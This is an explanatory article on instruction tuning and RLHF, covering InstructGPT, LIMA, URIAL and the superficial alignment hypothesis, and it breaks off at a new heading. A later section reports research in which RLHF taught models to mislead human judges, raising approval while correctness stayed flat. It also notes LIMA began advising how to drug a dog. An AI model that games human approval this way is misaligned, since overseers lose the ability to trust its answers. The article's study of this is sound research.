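# Controlling the factuality and politeness of language models with small instruction sets and RLHF

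## What are instruction tuning and RLHF, and how are they combined?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model into an assistant. Both come after pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which the model acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world from internet text. During instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. During RLHF, it generates its own answers, and training makes the kinds people prefer more likely. OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, a group of models from early 2022, and reused the approach for ChatGPT. The combination became the usual starting point for building assistants.

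Developers also use these methods to control particular properties of an answer, such as factuality and politeness. These two respond differently to training, because factuality depends on facts about the world, while politeness depends on how a reader interprets the wording.

### From predicting text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities and appending it. A base model is a language model trained only on this prediction task, which does not distinguish questions or requests as text that calls for a reply.

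*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes a sample that shows the effect. It comes from the largest version of GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The prompt defined serendipity and ended with "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 wrote a different and incorrect definition of serendipity, repeated the instruction, and then did the same thing twice more. This is quite a reasonable guess about how such a page would continue, because a definition followed by an instruction looks like a vocabulary worksheet, where the next thing is usually another item. GPT-3 may well have been able to write the sentence, but the prompt did not make a sentence the most likely continuation.

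Instruction tuning changes what is likeliest. Its data are demonstrations, each an instruction together with an answer for the model to imitate. For the serendipity prompt, one of OpenAI's contractors wrote a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom, "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". Training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer. If $x$ is the instruction and $y$ the demonstrated answer, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, then the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

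$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to the next demonstrated token, given the instruction and the answer so far. The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. If training raises the middle token's probability to 0.6, the answer's probability rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31. Training averages this loss over all the demonstrations and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower it.

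Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that instruction tuning mostly changes the data, though developers also leave the instruction's tokens out of the loss so that the model practices only answering. Because the correct output is given for each input, instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and many papers call it that. The sets of demonstrations can be tiny compared with the pretraining data. InstructGPT's covered fewer than 13,000 prompts, and LIMA, a later experiment, used about a thousand.

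### RLHF, step by step

RLHF usually starts with the instruction-tuned model, since that model already gives answers worth comparing. The model generates several answers to each prompt in a large set, and the answers differ because it picks tokens partly at random. People then record comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers can ask them to judge overall quality or one stated property, such as politeness.

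The next stage of training needs scores faster than human judges can give them. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of answering and scoring in this stage, and training could not continue until each answer had its score. Developers therefore train a reward model on the human comparisons to score answers in the judges' place. The reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number, and it tends to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred.

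The last step trains the policy. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

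The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $x \sim D$ means that the average runs over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $D$.
- $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the answer $y$ comes from the policy as it currently stands. No demonstration appears anywhere in the formula.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. Its parameters $\phi$ stay fixed while the policy changes.
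- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from, normally the instruction-tuned one.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It equals the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it is zero when the two distributions match.
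- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

In practice, this is also done in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the tokens of answers that scored higher than expected more probable and the tokens of other answers less probable. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small.

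The second half of the formula, the KL penalty, is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to the kind of answers that earlier models gave. On answers very different from those, its scores are unreliable, and some will be much too high. A policy trained only to maximise the score would drift towards these overrated answers, so the score would keep rising while the answers got worse. This failure is known as overoptimisation. The penalty counters it by reducing the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. For example, if the policy assigns each token of a 100-token answer twice the probability that the reference model does, the log-probabilities of the answer differ by 100 × log 2, or about 69. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the penalty is about 1.4 on the reward model's scale, so a change of this size is worthwhile only if it raises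 the reward model's score by more than that.

Ouyang and colleagues varied $\beta$ and had people rate the results. The ratings were best between 0.01 and 0.02. They were poor with no penalty and also at a value of 2, where the policy can hardly change.

### Two properties of an answer

Factuality is the degree to which the checkable claims in an answer are true or supported by evidence. For example, Lambert prints a model answer that says George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006 and served two terms, from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009. Each of those claims is true or false regardless of who reads it. Sometimes claims are judged against a given document instead of the world at large. A summary of a news article should contain only what is in the article, and a detail from elsewhere counts as made up. An answer can also mislead without stating a falsehood. The labelling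 instructions for InstructGPT give the example of a question asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer should reject the premise that she did, not say that the matter is unclear.

Factuality differs from honesty, which is whether a speaker says what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues wanted honest models but saw no way to tell what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true.

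Politeness is wording that shows regard for the other person, for example by softening a criticism, thanking them or acknowledging a difficulty. It contributes to warmth, the wider impression of friendliness and good intent. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one recommends practice and sleep and adds "stop overthinking it". The warm one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then recommends one practice run and some rest. The two replies give nearly the same advice and are equally accurate.

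Readers' reactions are better evidence of politeness than of factuality. If a reader finds a reply rude, that is evidence that it is rude, at least to similar readers, but finding a reply convincing is only weak evidence that it is true, since false claims can convince. Politeness is not arbitrary, because readers of similar background often agree, and factuality can be hard to establish when records are missing or experts disagree. RLHF relies on human approval, which bears directly on politeness but bears on factuality only as far as the judges know or check the facts.

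### InstructGPT as a worked example

InstructGPT is several generations old but still useful because its makers published the size of each dataset and compared the base, supervised and RLHF models. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test, wrote the demonstrations and judged the models' answers. The demonstrations covered 12,725 training prompts, most of them written by the contractors themselves. The answers were short, and half of those to contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were several times as many comparisons as prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels.

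The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor to limit costs. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The reward model learned the contractors' preferences, along with the instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote for them.

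Judged by the contractors' preferences, the method worked very well. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of cases. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the prompt that best made GPT-3 follow instructions, but InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against the prompted version. It won 73.4% against a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the supervised stage. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

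The supervised stage alone achieved a lot, and the choice of demonstrations seems to have mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which are largely academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The FLAN and T0 models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, with the model tuned on fewer than 13,000 prompts. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, while the public collections leaned towards classification and short answers.

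Both stages took much less computation than pretraining. The supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and the RLHF stage 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In its January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI takes this as a reason to think that the procedure mostly unlocks abilities GPT-3 already had. RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model's score fell from 64.3 to 43.7. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage raised it to 59.9, and the models called InstructGPT were trained this way. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not repair the losses in the smallest model, even with $\beta$ at a hundred times its usual value.

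The results on factuality are less clear. For tasks with a source text, such as summarisation, contractors marked whether each answer contained information absent from the source. The paper's text reports that 41% of GPT-3's answers did, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. The table in the announcement, which combines all model sizes, gives a somewhat lower figure for InstructGPT and adds the supervised model. The table below shows those results alongside the paper's scores for the largest models on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception.

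| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, tasks with a source text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

People preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, but training it on a reward for general preference had also made it make things up more than twice as often on these tasks. This may be because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness while they were producing training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Contractors could therefore prefer a full and useful summary despite one invented detail, and the reward model would learn to favor such summaries.

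The TruthfulQA results point the other way, and they may help explain why the supervised model looks so careful. Nearly half of that model's true answers were uninformative. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 85.2% of the supervised model's answers were true, against 61.0% of InstructGPT's, but only 20.6% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative. A model trained to imitate very short answers may invent less partly because it says less, though this is a guess because the table does not break invention down by length. Still, a low rate of false claims is hard to interpret without some measure of how much the answers contain.

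Training on general preferences can reward an answer that sounds considerate but accepts a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues report that when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered in a measured, considerate tone, described what "some experts" believe about the benefits, and noted that hard scientific evidence was lacking. They attributed this failure to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They also suspected that the model hedged on simple questions because of their instruction to reward humility.

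No evaluation measured InstructGPT's politeness directly. The closest was the rating for appropriateness, which RLHF raised by only about two percentage points over training on demonstrations alone. In a related test, models completed sentences, many with hostile openings, and an automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity, which the project's labelling instructions define as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". When asked to be polite and respectful, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. Without that request, they scored about the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When asked to be offensive, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, at 0.400 against 0.285. Its training had taught it to follow instructions about politeness more than to be polite by default.

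### Whether the pattern has held

Later experiments found that RLHF can both improve and harm factuality. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) found that it clearly reduced false claims in biomedicine and on open-domain questions, but had only a mild effect in specialised fields such as science. It also made answers more concise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives direct evidence that human approval is a weak measure of truth. RLHF raised approval by between 6.0% and 14.3% on question answering and programming, while correctness barely changed. On question answering with a task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that human judges accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

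The recipe has grown since InstructGPT. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that was trained on about a million demonstrations and about a million comparisons, and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Leading models now go through many rounds of such training, and much of the added computation goes into reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

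Combining supervised and reinforcement learning stages appears to matter for reasoning models, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), all four models with both stages answered factual questions more accurately than the models they were built from, whereas models with only one stage tended to do worse. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this with a 2025 result by Li and Ng, in which reinforcement learning often increased made-up claims even after a supervised stage. It also cites work suggesting that one reason is that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline, so they answer even questions that have no answer.

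## Why can a thousand examples be enough, and where do they fall short?

Later experiments produced a usable assistant from far fewer demonstrations than InstructGPT needed. A thousand examples can be enough to change how a model presents what it already knows, because that change is much the same in every answer. They improve skills such as mathematics much less, since each problem needs its own correct reasoning, and they don't make the model reliably safe.

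In 2021, before InstructGPT, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 short texts that expressed chosen values on sensitive topics. Human raters found that its answers moved closer to those values. The best-known attempt to build a general assistant from a small set is *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It used 1,000 demonstrations and ordinary supervised training, with no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning.

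### The LIMA experiment

The starting point was LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. The demonstrations came from six sources.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
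| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Prompts and answers together come to about 750,000 tokens. Nearly half of those are from wikiHow, because its articles are so long.

The researchers wanted varied prompts and answers in one consistent style. They drew questions from 174 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and took the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They selected Reddit examples by hand because voters there often reward jokes over information. The answers they wrote themselves have a uniform tone, and many acknowledge the question before answering it. The set also included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, each with a full or partial refusal and an explanation.

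Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. These were the versions available in April 2023. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, a closer comparison because the researchers trained it from the same base model, using 52,000 machine-written examples to LIMA's 1,000.

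The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, nine answers were excellent and four failed. These samples are small. Zhou and colleagues also disclose that the people who wrote most of the test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts, so the test may have been somewhat easier than one written by strangers.

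### Variety, quality and quantity

A second group of experiments varied the data, using a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6.

With 2,000 examples each, a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. It also outscored a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. This suggests that variety matters too, though the evidence is weaker because the two sites differ in other ways.

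Enlarging the Stack Exchange set by up to 16 times left the scores flat. All the added examples came from the same source and passed the same filters, so this shows only that more examples of the same kind added little. The grader also rated general helpfulness and did not check whether the answers were correct.

Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training set could help a great deal. LIMA's thousand examples were all single questions and answers, and in live tests it lost track of the request within three exchanges in six conversations out of ten. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. In a similar test, adding six examples with demanding formats, such as a product page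 with set headings, was enough for LIMA to write a structured marketing plan, although the set contained no marketing plans.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

It seems unlikely that a model could learn to hold a conversation from 30 dialogues alone. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model already had this ability and the examples only brought it out. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely during pretraining, and later training teaches it which of the many formats it already knows it should use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

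A simplified formula shows why. A base model has seen many kinds of text, such as worksheets, forum arguments and helpful replies. If $k$ stands for the kind of text, the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k)$$

The first factor is the probability that this kind of text comes next, and the second is the probability of $y$ within that kind. Under the hypothesis, instruction tuning mostly changes the first factor. For example, suppose a base model continues a question with a helpful reply only 2% of the time, and 70% of those replies contain the right date, so it gives a correct reply 1.4% of the time. If tuning raises the share of helpful replies to 95% and changes nothing else, correct replies rise to 66.5%. The model looks far more knowledgeable, but 30% of its helpful replies are still wrong.

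This also explains why so few examples can be enough. All thousand demonstrations push the model towards helpful replies, so their effects add up, whereas a particular fact might appear in only one of them. Politeness is more like format, because the same habits of wording suit many answers. Factuality depends both on the general habit of attempting an answer and on getting the particular fact right.

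LIMA is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis. It shows that people liked the answers, and people may like a well-presented answer whether or not the model's abilities have changed.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

A more direct test is to check where a tuned model differs from its base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the same answer so far, then checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

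Meta used RLHF to train the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The token this version chose was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length. They differed mainly near the start of answers and on words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Many of these words express politeness or caution, which suggests that this part of an assistant's manner requires only a small change to the model.

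The percentages probably overstate how similar the two models are. At each token, the base model was given the tuned model's answer so far, including the opening, which is the part it would have been least likely to write itself. A single token, such as a digit in a sum, can also decide whether an answer is right.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of each question. The text describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant in general terms and gives three sample answers. Each sample has an engaging opening, an ordered list of points and a short summary at the end. In one, the assistant is asked about torturing a friend, and it comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

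GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2. The average covers six qualities, three of which the table omits.

| Model and method | Factuality | Engagement | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, question only | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| 7B base, plain sample answers | 3.56 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
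| 7B base, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| 7B chat version, RLHF | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 70B base, question only | 3.78 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| 70B base, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| 70B chat version, RLHF | 4.54 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the larger base model scored slightly higher than the version Meta had trained with RLHF, and the smaller one came close. URIAL doesn't change the parameters and its examples cover only three questions, so the base models must already have had most of what they needed for these answers.

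For the smaller model, the factuality score rose from 3.56 to 4.16 when URIAL replaced plain sample answers. Some of this gain may be real, because a prompt that calls for a full, orderly answer can bring out more of a model's knowledge. Some may come from GPT-4 giving higher scores to answers that resemble its own, since the researchers modelled their samples on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants. They also advise against using URIAL everywhere, and say that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

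### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

One problem with the hypothesis is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed measure. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough.

The definition starts with a task $T$, which consists of possible inputs, a rule for how often each occurs, and a way to score outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$, such as 90%, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. Without any help, this program would have to be very long, because it would need to contain everything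 required to read English and solve the problems.

The last step is to give the program free use of a language model with parameters $\theta$. What remains is the conditional task complexity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ counts only what must be added to the model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

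No method can compute the shortest length in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of programs, which contained either a prompt, training examples and the code to train on them, or a small set of extra parameters for the model. The length includes the Python script and its data, but not standard software libraries.

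The programs store text that the language model has compressed. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 takes up about 1 + 2.3 + 0.2 = 3.5 bits. This total is the same as the loss used in instruction tuning, measured in base-2 logarithms. Examples to which the model already gives high probability therefore add very little to a program.

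The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", needed programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is still far smaller than the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pretrain Olmo3-7B.

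The gains flatten quickly. Olmo3-32B could reach 78.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, so the last six percentage points required a program about 275 times as long. Even the longest programs did not do much better.

LIMA's 750,000 tokens of data come to roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million bits, or 190 to 280 kilobytes, if a strong base model compresses ordinary English to two or three bits per token. That compression rate is an assumption, not a measurement from either study. The total is several hundred times the length of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, but less than a quarter of what the best IFEval scores required. A thousand long answers therefore carry more information than the number of examples suggests.

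However, a short program may still be hard to find. The measure counts only the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it, so a small set of extra parameters can count as short even if training it took hundreds of thousands of examples. These results therefore support the idea that pretraining supplies most of what a task needs, but they do not show that a thousand demonstrations would be enough to learn the rest. In addition, none of the three tasks measured politeness or factual knowledge.

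### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether models stop improving after a few examples. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to as many as 10,000 examples, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15. Under such a law, each additional example helps less, but accuracy keeps improving after the first thousand.

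This fits with LIMA because format and reasoning improved at different rates. In mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the sets grew. The answers already looked right after 100 examples, so someone who only glanced at them might think the training was complete.

In the same study, one copy of Llama 3 8B was trained on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand GSM8K mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the specialised version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the specialised version 0.24% of the time. The preference test behind LIMA's strong results can therefore favour a model that is wrong far more often, at least in mathematics. On the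 multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

Training can also add new knowledge, which the strictest form of the hypothesis rules out. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. A base model then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that required a further step. A model that had first practised multi-step reasoning scored 81% and 55%. Both models still made up details, and training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less truthful.

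In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) looked for the limit inside the model. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing its final layer alone. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer of Llama 2's base models to match the chat versions' next-token probabilities.

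This was enough to match the chat versions' scores on tests of toxicity and harmful requests. On average, it recovered 78% of their gains on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and 58% of their gains on GSM8K. In one example, the altered model set out a shopping problem neatly and calculated the three costs correctly, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694, which the chat version got right. Most of the measured gain in truthfulness therefore needed only a change in how the model chose its words, while arithmetic depended more on the layers below.

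Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both criticisms. They argue that the hypothesis never required performance to reach its maximum after a few examples, which is why their definition includes a target score. Some tasks may take very little information to do well, even if doing them perfectly takes a great deal. They also see no reason to count only changes to the final layer as superficial. In their tests, changing only the final layer gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives.

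Their reply works, but it makes the hypothesis less useful to someone planning a dataset. They set no threshold for how short a program or how high a score must be, so the hypothesis no longer predicts how many examples a given task will need. Raghavendra and colleagues' results are a better guide. A model can learn the format of a task from about a hundred examples, while its accuracy on hard problems keeps rising with thousands more.

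Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He agrees that base models have much more ability than they show, but thinks the evidence for it came from a narrow set of chat tests. He points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach some base models to write out long chains of reasoning, and that they then score higher on other reasoning tests too. He sees this as a change in behaviour that goes well beyond style.

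### Instruction sets today

Developers of general assistants have mostly moved to much larger sets. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best. Lambert now recommends about a million prompts as the basis for further training and says returns diminish quickly beyond that. Set sizes already varied widely in 2024, when Packt's *Creating an instruction dataset* listed fewer than 10,000 examples for the Yi models and 10 million for Llama 3, including its preference data.

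Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developers published all of its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training for the base model. The first used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The second (midtraining) used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the third trained the model to handle longer texts. The developers then trained the model as an assistant, using demonstrations, comparisons, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

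*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 examples in the instruction set for the version that answers without long reasoning, followed by 259,922 comparisons. A breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes about 302,000 examples from WildChat (a collection of real conversations with chatbots), 228,000 on using software tools, and 186,000 on programming in Python. Only 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, an older collection of demonstrations.

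The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About nine of those days went to training after the base model was complete, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. That is a much larger share than for InstructGPT.

Other recent recipes use even more demonstrations. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the figures for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives those for Turing, a 2026 model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe of the same name in detail.

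| Model | Year | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | under 13,000 prompts |
| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | 939,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2.15 million |
| Turing | 2026 | 5.27 million |
| Rufus-Air | 2026 | 9.01 million |

The reinforcement learning stages need far fewer prompts. OLMo 2 used 29,900, and each of Turing's four specialised stages used between 8,500 and 35,500. The model writes many answers to each prompt, 16 at a time in Turing's case, so a small set of prompts still produces a lot of training material.

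Most of the added demonstrations teach skills. In Rufus-Air's set, general chat makes up 17.7% of the examples and 12.2% of the tokens that the model learns to produce, while mathematics and coding by agents account for almost half of those tokens. Chang and colleagues treat supervised training as the stage that builds abilities and reinforcement learning as the later stage that refines them. They based some of their conclusions on experience rather than a full set of controlled comparisons, so their result does not show that nine million examples were necessary. Cost was less of an obstacle than it was for LIMA because they took all their examples from 17 public datasets, many of which contain machine-written answers.

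Changes in pretraining also make it harder to tell how much a small set achieves. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately included instructions and examples of reasoning, so the finished base model had already seen many assistant-style answers. A thousand demonstrations might achieve more with such a model than they did with LLaMA in 2023. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using model versions from before midtraining.

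### Choosing a small set

Small sets are still useful for narrower goals. Lambert says they can work very well for chat that doesn't require harder skills such as mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches what it calls the LIMA principle. The book advises developers to cover many kinds of tasks, check that every answer is correct, mix short and long answers, and remove anything that overlaps with the tests.

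LIMA's experiments suggest that the prompts should differ from one another and resemble the ones users will send, while the answers should share the style the developer wants. Any structure that matters, such as a conversation or a report with fixed headings, should appear at least a few times in the examples. If the model fails at one kind of request, a few dozen examples of that kind may help more than thousands of others. Smaller models may need a little more data, since the researchers found that training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples.

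Reading the model's answers during training is also important. Zhou and colleagues found that as training continued, LIMA gave lower probability to Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its examples and getting worse. But ChatGPT's ratings of LIMA's own answers rose over the same period, so the researchers chose the final version by hand, using its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside.

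A small set suits politeness because a developer can show the desired wording in every example. A later project made models warmer with 1,617 conversations. For factuality, a small set can teach habits, such as correcting a false premise or admitting uncertainty, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the facts users might ask about. Better habits may still improve factuality scores. In tests by Chen and colleagues, training on LIMA's data raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 34% to 42% for Llama 2 7B, and from 23% to 51% for the 13B model.

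LIMA was less reliable than commercial assistants. The LIMA paper reports that an unlucky choice of tokens or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. In a test of 30 sensitive prompts, 80% of LIMA's answers were judged safe, but only six out of ten were when the user had a malicious purpose. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example. But when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food without anyone noticing, LIMA recommended a sedating allergy drug and began to explain how to use it.

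Training on LIMA's thousand examples made Llama 2 less safe than it was with no instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues measured a harm score of 3.84 for the 7B base model and 4.63 after this training, compared with 1.00 for the chat versions. This may be because a model that has learned to follow instructions also follows harmful ones more effectively, and the 13 refusals in LIMA's data were too few to prevent it. The base model scored 1.29 with URIAL's prompt, which has only three examples, but one of them deals with a harmful request.

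## Can instruction tuning make a model less truthful?

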